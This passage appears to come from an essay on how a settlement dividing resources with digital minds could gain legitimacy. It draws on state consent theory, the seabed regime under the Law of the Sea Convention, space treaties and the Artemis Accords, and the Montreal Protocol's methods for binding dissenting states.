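These figures depend on some contestable classifications. The most important is India, which V-Dem counts as an electoral autocracy, meaning that it holds elections but they fall short of free and fair. India has nearly 1.5 billion people, so counting it as a democracy would raise the share from 26% to about 44%. Nord and colleagues classify Indonesia and Mexico as borderline autocracies, and adding those two would bring the total to just under half. Nigeria and Kenya are borderline democracies, and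 excluding only them would lower the share from 26% to about 23%. The share also depends on the date. In 2005 half of humanity lived in democracies, so the same set of ratifications would have carried the authority of twice as large a share of the world's people.

Far fewer than 26% of people would have actively chosen the governments that ratified. Suppose, for illustration, that three quarters of a democracy's inhabitants are eligible to vote, two thirds of those turn out, and half of the voters back the parties that form the government. Then a quarter of the inhabitants chose the government, and a quarter of 26% is about 6.5% of humanity.

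That smaller number is the wrong measure of democratic authority, though, because democracies also bind people who voted for the losing side. They can justify this because everyone had an equal vote and the losers may win next time. A permanent settlement would remove the second reason.

It would also be wrong to count the other 74% as having refused. Unelected governments sometimes bargain hard for their people, and many of those people might be pleased with the result, but nobody could learn that from the ratification.

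### States as the best available agents

Defenders of state consent can accept all of this and reply that the alternatives are worse. Thomas Christiano, in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, asks how far democratic principles and cosmopolitan ones, which treat people everywhere as moral equals, can guide an international order in which states remain central. His answer is a "fair democratic association" of states, which Álvarez (2016) contrasts with attempts to make international institutions democratic directly. Martí, in *Symposium on Thomas Christiano’s Views on the Legitimacy of the International Order*, calls this a statist view, but a very qualified one, because the autonomy Christiano wants to preserve is that of democratic states.

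One reason to work through states is that they already have the parliaments, courts, political parties and press that democracy needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Authority* finds that the kinds of parties and interest groups a working democracy needs don't exist at the international level, even in an early form. Besson and Martí likewise regard states as the institutions best organised to represent their peoples democratically.

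Another reason is that people's stakes in international decisions differ. For example, trade is a much smaller part of the American economy than of many others, so a worldwide ballot on trade rules would give people with very little to lose the same say as people with a lot to lose.

Requiring consent also protects weak states, because a small country can refuse terms that a coalition of governments could impose on it under majority rule. But the right to refuse doesn't protect a country that signs because refusal would ruin it, as in the Uruguay Round, so it matters that Christiano's association is meant to be fair.

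The international lawyer Samantha Besson gives consent a smaller role in *Law Beyond the State*. Besson thinks that consent gets its value from democracy and does not explain why international law has authority, and calls the argument that it does long discredited. In an article on state consent and disagreement, Besson treats democratic consent as the basis for an exception, so that a democratic people may have a claim not to be bound by a rule it hasn't accepted. The exception applies only if the state respects its citizens' political equality and the consent is free, fair and informed. An autocracy's signature may create a legal obligation, but on this account it lacks the democratic value that makes consent worth respecting.

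### A permanent decision about the species

Christiano and Besson developed these accounts for matters such as trade and ordinary treaty-making. They fit a settlement less well.

The argument from unequal stakes is much weaker here, because a settlement would limit what is left for everyone's descendants, whereas trade rules matter more to Singapore than to the United States. When stakes are roughly equal, giving each person an equal say is more attractive in principle, and the case for deciding through states depends on the practical point that no worldwide democracy exists.

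The right to refuse would also protect weak states less than usual, because it helps a country only if the country can accept having no agreement. Digital minds and their owners would keep acquiring resources during the talks, so a poor country that held out for better terms could fall further behind every year. The states with the most computing hardware could wait much longer before the delay hurt them.

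If the treaty needed every state's consent, any one state could block it for the rest. Besson and Martí call this kind of problem the "double bind" of equal state consent, because the rule that gives each state a say can also paralyse the organisation. Treaties can put pressure on states that never joined, as the ozone agreements did, but a body that binds those states against their will no longer relies on consent.

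Besson's requirement of informed consent may be the hardest to meet. Nobody knows how fast the economy will grow, how many digital minds there will be, or what they will need. Democracies often consent to policies whose effects are uncertain and correct them later, but they couldn't correct a permanent settlement, so they would have to get it right the first time.

Another difficulty with thinking of governments as agents is that an agent's authority has limits. If you hire someone to manage your house for five years, you expect them to find tenants and repair the roof, not to sell the house. Similarly, voters who elect a government for five years authorise it to run the country's affairs, including its ordinary treaties, but it is doubtful that this authority covers giving up resources on behalf of everyone who will ever live there.

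States could fix part of this. They could hold referendums on the settlement itself. They could ratify it twice, with an election in between, as Sweden does when it amends its constitution. They could also adopt Buchanan and Keohane's periodic reaffirmation, though a renewal might come due when digital minds were strong enough to do without a deal. These measures would make it much more plausible that the quarter of humanity living in democracies had agreed, but they would do very little for people whose governments can rig a referendum as easily as an election.

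## The seabed and the Moon: resources owned by humanity

Treaties usually give rights to states, but the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea also gives property to humanity. Under the Convention, the minerals of the deep ocean floor belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. Unlike the UNESCO recommendation, the Convention binds the states that ratify it. It also deals with actual resources, and it comes closer than any other treaty to a mandate for setting humanity's share.

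### From Pardo's speech to the Convention

In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked a committee of the General Assembly to consider who should own the ocean floor. Polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, lie across large parts of it, and many people then expected mining to start soon. Pardo feared that states would rush to claim the seabed. As Egede and Charles explain, a 1958 treaty on the continental shelf seemed to let coastal states extend their claims into the deep sea as far as their technology allowed.

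Pardo wanted a special agency to hold the seabed as a trustee for states. He didn't want the General Assembly to do it, because small states have the same vote there as large ones, and he thought the technologically advanced states would never accept that. He was right, and the disagreement over votes lasted for decades.

In December 1970 the General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction to be the common heritage of mankind. In law, this means that a resource belongs to humanity as a whole and no state may appropriate it. The vote was 108 to none, with 14 abstentions, and the United States voted in favour. But the declaration was not binding and set up no agency. When states adopted the Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, by 130 votes to 4 with 17 abstentions, the United States voted against it.

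### What the Convention grants

*Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, in Part XI of the Convention, sets out the rules. "The Area" is the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, about half of the world's ocean floor. Article 137 forbids states, companies and individuals to appropriate any part of it, and bars anyone from recognising such a claim. All rights in its resources are "vested in mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority shall act."

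"Resources" here means minerals, so this grant doesn't cover fish or the water above. Under Article 157, the Authority has only the powers that the Convention expressly gives it, plus the incidental powers it needs to use them. It can write rules for mining, award contracts, collect payments and protect the marine environment, but it has no general power to act on humanity's behalf, even about the oceans.

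The Authority can't sell the deposits either. Article 137 makes the resources inalienable, which means nobody can transfer ownership of them before they are mined. A miner that follows the rules can own and sell the nodules it brings up. Article 140 requires that mining benefit mankind as a whole, with particular attention to developing countries and to peoples who have not yet gained independence, and that the Authority share the financial benefits equitably.

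Under Article 311 of the Convention, the parties also agree never to amend the basic principle of common heritage or join a treaty that departs from it, though they can change almost everything else. A settlement might need a similar arrangement, with a fixed core and other terms that can be revised.

The Authority's members are states, which take part as sovereign equals, and people appear in Part XI only as beneficiaries. They can't vote in the Authority, instruct it, dismiss its officials or take it to court for neglecting their interests. Governments act as their trustees, so the Authority's power rests on consent given through governments, as it does under any other treaty, and that consent doesn't come from the people wherever they can't choose their government.

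### How the Authority decides

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), which covers the Authority's most recent session, lists its members as 172 states together with the European Union, Niue, the Cook Islands and Palestine. Every member has a seat and one vote in the Assembly, which sets general policy and the budget and elects the Council. Only 85 member states took part in the Assembly in July 2026.

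The Council of 36 has more control over mining. The International Seabed Authority's *Structure and Mandate of the Council* sets out how the Assembly fills the seats, which fall into five groups:

- Group A: four large consumers or importers of the metals found on the seabed;
- Group B: four of the largest investors in seabed mining;
- Group C: four large exporters of the same metals;
- Group D: six developing states with special interests, such as landlocked states, island states or states with large populations;
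- Group E: eighteen states chosen so that the whole Council has a fair geographical balance.

For voting, each of the first three groups forms a chamber, and the developing states in the last two groups together form a fourth. The Council tries to reach consensus first. If it can't, a substantive decision needs two-thirds of the votes, and it fails if a majority in any one chamber opposes it. Three states in a four-member chamber can therefore block a decision that the other 33 support. France, Germany and South Korea won investor seats for the term starting in 2027. Together they have about 2.5% of the world's people and could block almost any substantive decision.

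The rule for approving mining plans gives investors even more protection. When the Authority's expert commission recommends a plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber, so two of the four investor states can block a rejection. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally goes through after 60 days.

UNCLOS Debate, a website that collects arguments about the Convention, traces chamber voting to a 1970 proposal by the Nixon administration. Chamber voting was meant to protect minorities while keeping one vote for each state. It also answers Pardo's worry, since small states have an equal vote in the Assembly and industrial states can defend their investments in the Council. But the minorities it protects are mainly economic interests. No Council member represents future generations, who will own whatever remains. A large population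 can help a developing state win a seat in Group D, but every Council member has one vote, however many people it represents.

American critics think this protection is too weak. UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Agreement does not give U.S. a true veto* argues that one country could block only the decisions that require consensus, and that a simple majority might get around the two-thirds rule by labeling a substantive decision "procedural." The first point is correct, but those decisions include the most important ones, the rules for exploitation and for sharing the benefits, and a single Council member can hold up either. The second point is less convincing because, under Article 161, if members dispute which voting rule applies, the Council must use the stricter one unless it decides otherwise by that stricter rule.

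That may be partly why the benefit-sharing duty still has no agreed formula after more than forty years. The Authority's Finance Committee has been working on a "common heritage fund", and in July 2026 several governments, including Costa Rica and Brazil, asked for other options to be properly considered. Some delegates doubted that there would be much to share. Oceans North, a conservation group, cited an economic model in which seabed mining would cost mines on land $1.9 billion in a peak year, far more than the Authority would earn. Oceans North is a campaigner, and the model describes an industry that doesn't exist yet. If the figure is roughly right, some poor countries that export metals would lose from a scheme meant to favour them, unless somebody compensated them from other funds.

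The same session raised doubts about accountability. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many participants were dismayed when the Council, in its last hour, adopted several decisions it had never discussed in open session. The Finance Committee complained that 49 members were at least two years behind on their contributions and that six had never paid. The proposed combined budget for 2027 and 2028 was about $30.7 million, which is very little for managing half of the ocean floor.

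### What the 1994 agreement gave up

The original Part XI was much less friendly to industry. It obliged mining companies to share technology with developing countries and with the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run for mankind. States had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine. Part XI also capped seabed production to protect mines on land. After a review conference, three-quarters of the parties could have changed the mining system for all of them, including those that voted no. The Reagan administration objected to each of these provisions. The United States stayed out of the convention, and so did most other industrial states.

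By the early 1990s the Law of the Sea Convention was about to come into force with almost no industrialized states taking part. Governments negotiated a second treaty, the *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), whose preamble refers to "market-oriented approaches". It prevails over Part XI wherever the two conflict. It removed the compulsory transfer of technology, the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise, which now has to start with joint ventures. It also introduced chamber voting in its present form, and required the Assembly to base its decisions on the Council's recommendations in financial matters and in any matter where both bodies have authority.

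The agreement also dropped the review conference's power under the original Convention to revise the division of a common resource and bind members who objected. This is probably the most important concession for a settlement, because industrial states would not join until that power was gone.

Even the rule for bringing the agreement into force favoured those states. The agreement needed the consent of 40 states, including at least seven pioneers of seabed mining, at least five of them developed countries. States that had already ratified the Convention could accept the new terms by signing and not objecting for a year. More than a dozen early members have never formally joined the agreement, but the Authority operates on the revised terms for everyone.

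The renegotiation was arguably a sensible bargain. It kept the ownership clause and the duty to share benefits, and nearly all the industrial states then joined. Without them, the miners would all have remained outside the Authority that was meant to govern them. But developing countries had already accepted the Convention as a package, and they had to reopen that bargain because the states with the technology were able to wait. The states that refused to join gained more influence over the final terms than many of those that had ratified.

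The United States signed the agreement on 29 July 1994, the day after its adoption, but the Senate has never approved either treaty. The rules still reserve a Group A seat on the Council for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force, which was the United States. In July 2026, the Assembly elected Italy to Group A on the understanding that it would give up the seat if the United States joined.

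### The American applications

On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14285, which told federal agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in areas beyond national jurisdiction. The order relies on the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, a largely dormant law. Under that Act, the United States claims no sovereignty over the seabed but treats mining there as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, so a company can own the minerals it collects even if nobody owns the seabed. Part XI rejects this view and recognizes no claim to minerals recovered outside its rules.

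The Canadian firm The Metals Company wants to mine the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Two of its subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga, while an American subsidiary is applying for permission under the 1980 Act. When the company announced the American plan in March 2025, Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law.

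The Authority's response has been slow and mostly procedural. The Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations, and in January 2026 Carvalho wrote to all 21 of them. All replied that they had nothing to report. In May the company's two subsidiaries took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), these are the first contentious cases the chamber has heard. On 18 July the chamber issued interim orders that did not settle who was right, but required the Authority to give the contractors more information about the inquiry and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute.

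A few days later the Council extended the exploration contract of the subsidiary that Nauru sponsors. Several governments stressed that the extension did not clear the company of wrongdoing. Greenpeace objected that the company had used data collected under the Authority's contracts to help prepare its American application. Members also disagreed on whether to ask the chamber for an advisory opinion on unilateral mining, and postponed the matter until 2027.

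The American applications overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of seabed that the Authority has reserved for the Enterprise and developing countries. If mining goes ahead there, the United States will have licensed a private company to take minerals that the Convention sets aside for them.

American officials told the July session that they had approved no applications, but the process has moved quickly since then. In August the government published The Metals Company's combined application for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that two conservation groups sued on 30 September over the government's certification of an exploration application, a step towards a licence. They complained that the government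 had released none of the relevant documents for public review. The Metals Company expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026) reported in June that an application from another company, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., had passed an early check.

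The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, but no one can yet mine commercially under its rules because the mining code for exploitation is still a draft. 46 countries want a moratorium or pause until scientists know more about the damage mining would do. China argues that finishing the code would be the best answer to unilateral mining. Campaigners reply that rushing it would lead to the damage the Authority is supposed to prevent. An Authority that takes its duty to mankind seriously will probably move more slowly than a single government that wants the metal.

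If the permits come through, the Authority has no navy to stop the company from mining. It could try to end the company's exploration contracts, and its members could refuse to recognise American titles. Canada, Nauru and Tonga might also have duties under Article 139, which makes member states responsible for the conduct of their companies. A buyer of the nodules would face some legal risk in almost every country except the United States. That risk could deter banks and metal traders, but it would matter less if American buyers took the whole supply.

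The United States might still have obligations that don't depend on joining the Convention. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of state practice, requires it to prevent pollution and assess environmental damage. Mathlouthi separates these duties from the Convention's bargain over who gets the minerals. If that is correct, a country outside the Convention must take care not to damage the common heritage while it mines. That leaves the harder question of whether it must share the proceeds, and a settlement would be mostly about sharing.

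### The Outer Space Treaty and the Moon Agreement

Seabed nodules would matter little in a long-run division with digital minds. The Sun emits about two billion times the energy that reaches the Earth, and digital minds could live beside solar collectors in space far more easily than humans. One ten-thousandth of the Sun's output, the fraction humans would keep under Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, is still some 200,000 times all the sunlight that falls on the Earth. So a percentage share would be meaningless until negotiators decided whether the total includes resources in space.

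The basic law is the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967, months before Pardo's speech. It has more than 110 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Article I calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind" and leaves all states free to take part. Article II prohibits national appropriation of space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means.

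States can't own the Moon by claiming it, but it is much less clear whether a company can own ice that it digs out. Supporters of ownership compare this to fishing, as the United States does for seabed mining. Critics answer that the comparison fails when the resource is small and fixed. Useful ice on the Moon seems to lie mainly in cold craters near the poles, and a company that removed all the ice from a crater would have taken what made it valuable, even without claiming the crater itself. Sunlight raises a similar problem, because although a solar collector doesn't use up the Sun, it occupies an orbit and shades what lies behind it.

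Private ownership isn't a complete way around Article II either. Article VI makes states responsible for their private operators and requires them to authorise and supervise those operators' activities, so the word "national" in Article II doesn't clearly leave companies and individuals free to claim territory. A state that enforced a company's claim to a crater against everyone else would be hard to distinguish from a state claiming the crater.

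The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, and applies the same rule to the other bodies of the solar system apart from the Earth. Its parties agree to set up an international regime to govern mining once mining is about to become feasible, and to share the benefits equitably. This would require something like the Seabed Authority, but the agreement does not create such a body and leaves its powers and voting rules for later.

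Few states joined the agreement, which had 17 parties after Saudi Arabia became the first to leave in January 2024. The United States, Russia and China have not joined, and France and India signed but never ratified it. In the United States, supporters of space settlement lobbied against the agreement because they feared an international regime would discourage investment, and the government never signed it.

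### The Artemis Accords

The United States took a different route in 2015, when Congress passed a law that lets American citizens own resources they extract in space but disclaims any sovereignty over celestial bodies. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. In 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, which set out principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. The signatories affirm that extracting space resources does not inherently amount to national appropriation. They also accept temporary "safety zones" around their operations, where others should avoid harmful interference.

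Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory of the Artemis Accords on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). The Accords now have more than four times as many signatories as the Moon Agreement has members, and some states, such as Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands, belong to both. They can argue that the two are compatible, since the Moon Agreement also allows for eventual mining. Saudi Arabia signed the Accords in 2022 and announced its withdrawal from the Moon Agreement about six months later.

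The Accords are a political commitment without legal force, and signing brings closer cooperation with NASA, so a government may join for reasons that have little to do with property. Most of the 77 signatories joined after the text was final and had no part in writing it. The Accords also contain no formula for sharing resources and no body that could adopt one. The 77 signatures therefore should not be counted as votes for a division of space. Russia and China, which plan their own lunar station, have not signed.

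Still, the Accords may shape the law more than the Moon Agreement has. Courts and governments interpret a treaty partly by how its parties behave under it. If dozens of states treat extracted resources as private property and few object, that reading of the Outer Space Treaty will become harder to dispute. A small group would then have settled who may own the solar system's resources without asking for a mandate. The UN's space committee is still discussing principles for space resources.

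### Humanity as owner

States have been more willing to declare resources common than to say how they will share them. All the major powers joined the Outer Space Treaty, which left distribution open, but none joined the Moon Agreement, which promised a regime for sharing. The Convention on the Law of the Sea is more hopeful because it combines a duty to share with nearly universal membership. Reaching that membership took large concessions, however, and the United States, which they were mainly meant to win over, still has not joined.

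Agreeing on a division before anyone knows who will gain may be easier, but this depends on how clearly states can foresee their own position. The Moon Agreement of 1979 failed where the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had succeeded, even though no state could exploit the Moon in either year. By 1979 governments had spent years negotiating over the seabed, and they knew what they might give up by accepting a phrase like "common heritage". The countries with the most computing hardware can already guess how they would fare in a division with digital minds.

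Both regimes also had an advantage over a general settlement, because hardly anyone owned nodules or lunar ice when the negotiations began. A state that accepted common ownership gave up only possible future gains, whereas a settlement that covered farmland, power stations or mines would take property from its current owners. A settlement limited to resources beyond Earth would be easier to authorise, and it might be enough, since almost all the energy is there. It could still be disputed, as the seabed regime was once a powerful state thought the unowned resource was worth having.

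The main sanction in seabed mining would also be harder to apply in space. A company that mines nodules has to ship them home and find a buyer, and at that point other states can refuse to recognise its title. Digital minds that collected sunlight in orbit and used it to run their own hardware would have nothing to ship. Their owners might still need launches, spare parts and customers on Earth, so other states would keep some leverage, but that leverage would shrink as space industry became more self-sufficient.

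Neither regime has faced a non-human claimant. The Convention protects deep-sea animals as part of an environment that humans must look after, but gives them no share of the resources. A digital mind with legal personality in a member state might be able to get a mining contract if that state sponsored it, since the Convention allows "juridical persons" to be contractors. It would then be mining mankind's property for profit, as The Metals Company hopes to do.

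To receive a share of the seabed as an owner, a digital mind would presumably have to count as part of mankind. Nothing suggests that the drafters meant the word so broadly. They were thinking about rich and poor countries, and nobody asked them whether non-humans might one day have a claim. The Authority would exceed its mandate if it gave away part of the resources for the benefit of anyone outside mankind. The parties have also promised never to amend the common heritage principle, so the Convention, on its ordinary reading, already fixes humanity's share of the deep seabed at 100%, with no date for reconsidering it.

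## The ozone treaties: binding states that refuse

The Seabed Authority has had little influence over the United States, which never joined it. Governments trying to protect the ozone layer have had far more success with reluctant states. The ozone layer, a part of the upper atmosphere, absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers then used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, could rise to this layer and destroy ozone. States responded in 1985 with the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to little more than research and unspecified "appropriate" measures. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) added limits on producing and consuming these chemicals.

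Every UN member now belongs to the Montreal Protocol. The Protocol has one method for parties that oppose a decision and another for states that have not joined. A settlement with digital minds would probably need both.

### Outvoting a dissenting state

When states amend a treaty, the change normally binds only those that ratify it. The Montreal Protocol follows this rule for controls on new chemicals, and ratification is slow. DeSombre (2000) reports in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that 170 states had joined the Protocol by September 1999, but only 136 had accepted the 1990 amendment and 99 the 1992 amendment.

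Article 2(9) lets the parties bring forward a deadline or deepen a cut for chemicals that the Protocol already covers, using a faster method called an adjustment. The secretariat circulates the proposal six months before the meeting, and the parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough. The adjustment takes effect six months after the official notice goes out, without ratification. It binds every party, and those that voted against it cannot opt out.

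Adjustments can bind states much faster than amendments. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the adjustments agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992 bound all the parties from the following September. The amendment from the same meeting still didn't bind 71 of the 170 parties seven years later. Adjustments have also made big changes. The original Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, but adjustments required them to phase out the chemicals completely by 1996.

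The voting rule has changed once. In the 1987 text, reproduced by UNEP (the UN's environment programme), the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The heaviest users could therefore block a decision. The 1990 amendment, in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), replaced this condition with two separate majorities, one among developing countries that use little of the chemicals and one among all other parties. Neither group can now outvote the other. But no single state has a veto, and within the second group Monaco's vote counts as much as that of the United States.

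The parties seem never to have needed the vote. They have agreed on many adjustments since 1990, several of which appear in UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, and there is no sign that they adopted any over a formal objection. So nobody knows whether a large state would obey an adjustment it had voted against. The voting rule may still have mattered, because a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to compromise that it would not have under a pure consensus rule. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happened.

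A dissenting state could also withdraw from the Protocol on a year's notice, once it had been under the limits for four years. It would then face the trade restrictions on non-parties described below, so each of the two methods makes the other more effective.

The authority to outvote a dissenting state still comes from consent, because every party accepted the voting procedure when it joined. Agreeing to a procedure is different from agreeing to each result, but relying on that agreement is easier to defend when the possible results are limited. A state that joined in 1988 couldn't have known that CFCs would be gone from rich countries by 1996, but it knew that an adjustment could affect only the chemicals on the treaty's list. If a settlement body could change humanity's share by a two-thirds vote, a state that joined would be accepting a far wider range of outcomes, unless the treaty guaranteed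 a minimum share that the vote couldn't reduce.

### Restricting trade with non-parties

The Protocol affects states outside it mainly through Article 4, which restricts what parties may trade with them. Under the current text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, parties had to stop importing the main CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) from non-parties at the start of 1990, and stop exporting them to non-parties at the start of 1993. Parties also had to list products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those products from non-parties. They promised to discourage exports to non-parties of the technology for making the chemicals, and to give no new subsidies or loans for such exports.

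One part of the plan failed. Article 4 required the parties to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided a ban wasn't feasible. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but can't tell by looking at a circuit board whether it was cleaned with them.

Two further rules make Article 4 more precise than an ordinary trade boycott, because they tie the penalty to what a state does about each chemical as well as to whether it has signed. A meeting of the parties can exempt a non-party that obeys the limits and supplies the data to prove it. And a state that belongs to the Protocol but hasn't accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical.

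None of this places a legal duty on a non-party. The parties regulate their own trade, and the non-party has to choose between the chemicals and access to the parties' market. This choice is less harsh than the one poor countries faced in the Uruguay Round, because Article 4 affects only trade connected to damage to the ozone layer.

It is harder to establish how much these restrictions contributed to universal membership. The economist Scott Barrett gives them much of the credit, because they took away the advantage of staying out while others paid for the cuts. Taiwan is perhaps the best evidence for his view. It couldn't join the Protocol or receive money under it, but it phased out CFCs, partly because its exporters feared the restrictions.

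China and India are evidence that the restrictions weren't enough by themselves. Both stayed out at first and objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemicals. Developing countries with low consumption could also delay the cuts by ten years. The parties acknowledged in the amended text that these countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

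Many states may also have had little to lose. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts in CFC emissions were about as large as countries would have made voluntarily. DeSombre writes that American companies came to support the treaty because they already expected strict rules at home and didn't want foreign competitors to escape them. DuPont, the largest American producer, and other CFC makers were also developing substitutes, so a worldwide ban would create customers for their new products.

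Over 160 parties have accepted the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits another group of refrigerants, even though its ban on trade with non-parties doesn't begin until 2033. Some may be acting early to avoid the ban. Still, the record as a whole suggests that the threat of trade restrictions worked because states also had funding, time to adjust and cheap alternatives. The threat probably mattered most for the last hesitant states, since the market outside the Protocol shrank each time another state joined.

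### What the law says about third states

Article 4 is built around a basic rule of international law in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which is separate from the Vienna ozone convention. Under Article 34 of the 1969 convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state (one that isn't a party) without that state's consent. Article 35 requires a third state to accept an obligation expressly and in writing, but under Article 36, a third state offered a right is presumed to agree until it indicates otherwise. Article 37 makes it difficult for the parties to change an obligation or take back a right that they meant to be permanent.

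The parties to a settlement could therefore offer a non-party some of the resources they control without waiting for its signature, but they couldn't oblige it to give up any of its own.

The main possible exception lawyers recognise is custom, which Article 38 leaves room for. A rule that begins in a treaty can come to bind everyone if states in general follow it and regard it as law. In *Against Consent*, Guzman (2012) argues that custom binds states without their agreement, since a state may fail to object because the rule doesn't affect it yet or because objecting would be awkward. A state can escape as a "persistent objector", but only by objecting openly and consistently before the rule becomes established. States formed later never get this chance. A government determined to go on creating digital minds would have good reason to object from the start and keep objecting, so custom would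 be least useful against the states that the rule was chiefly meant to restrain.

Persistent objection doesn't work against peremptory norms, a small group of rules that no state may set aside, such as the prohibitions of genocide, slavery and torture. States could conceivably come to accept that the ban on slavery covers digital minds. But Guzman points out that there is no agreed method for identifying these norms, let alone for creating one when it is needed. They are also an unlikely source for something as specific as a percentage of the world's energy. They would be more useful as a limit on the settlement, because a treaty that conflicts with one is void.

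Some lawyers have also claimed that a treaty about a particular place can create an "objective regime" that holds for everyone. Their favourite example is the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve states signed in 1959. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and suspends the parties' disputes over territory. The parties promise to make appropriate efforts, consistent with the UN Charter, to keep anyone from acting there against the treaty's principles. The treaty still has fewer than sixty parties, but outsiders have mostly left Antarctica alone.

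In 1983 Malaysia objected at the UN General Assembly that a small, self-selected group was managing a continent that should belong to mankind. It joined the Antarctic Treaty in 2011. The treaty has won more acceptance than the legal theory that it binds outsiders. The UN's International Law Commission considered a rule on such "objective regimes" when it drafted the law of treaties, but left it out. Antarctica is also expensive to reach and hardly anyone has wanted to break the rules there, so the lack of conflict doesn't show that outsiders felt bound. A settlement covering sunlight in space might also avoid conflict for a while, until large collectors became profitable.

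The International Court of Justice went further in its *Reparation for Injuries* opinion of 1949. In September 1948, members of a Zionist armed group had killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, in Jerusalem. The General Assembly asked the court whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for such a death even if that state, like Israel at the time, wasn't a UN member. The court said it could, because fifty states, as the vast majority of the international community, had been able to create an organisation with "objective international personality". This meant that non-members also had to treat the UN as a legal person with claims of its own.

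States could therefore probably create a settlement body that non-parties had to recognise, and that could bring claims against them. The opinion doesn't let the body legislate for non-parties, and it could claim compensation only if a non-party had broken an existing duty. The court's reasoning also depends on who counted as the international community. When the fifty states founded the UN in 1945, nearly a third of the world's people lived under colonial rule and had no state that could have joined.

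The UN Security Council can give binding orders to every UN member, but this power comes from the UN Charter, which those members have accepted, and covers only threats to peace.

### The case against requiring consent

Guzman thinks international law relies too much on consent. His argument depends on economists' distinction between a Pareto improvement, which makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, which requires only that the winners gain more than the losers lose. If every state must agree, only Pareto improvements can pass, and a state that would lose a little can block a change that would help the others a great deal.

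The winners can sometimes pay the losers to agree, which is roughly what the Multilateral Fund did. But bargaining gets harder as more states take part. Guzman compares the 23 states that negotiated the first world trade agreement after the Second World War with the 153 members of the WTO in 2012, whose latest round of talks had gone on for over a decade without success. The problem is worse for public goods, which benefit even those who don't contribute, because a state does best by staying outside the agreement while the others restrain themselves. A treaty could require every state to join before it binds any of them, but then one real opponent could block it.

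One solution is to change what happens if there is no deal. In the 1950s Iceland, worried that British trawlers were exhausting its fish, claimed exclusive rights up to twelve miles from its coast. It later extended the claim to fifty miles and then to 200, despite British protests, clashes at sea and a ruling by the International Court of Justice in Britain's favour. Other coastal states made similar claims, and by 1982 some 77 of them had a 200-mile economic or fishing zone. The United States, the Soviet Union and Japan opposed the trend but couldn't stop it. By the time states wrote 200-mile economic zones into the Convention on the Law of the Sea, foreign fleets had already lost the freedom to fish there. The United States stayed out of the Convention but claimed its own 200-mile zone in 1983. Guzman admits that this method can feel like coercion.

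His proposal is more modest than his title suggests. He considers a world legislature utopian and wants states to give more weight to the non-binding rules of international organisations and to the decisions of tribunals. He accepts that consent protects states from bad rules, but he doesn't think legitimacy requires unanimity, since hardly anyone would call it democratic to require unanimity for a country's ordinary laws.

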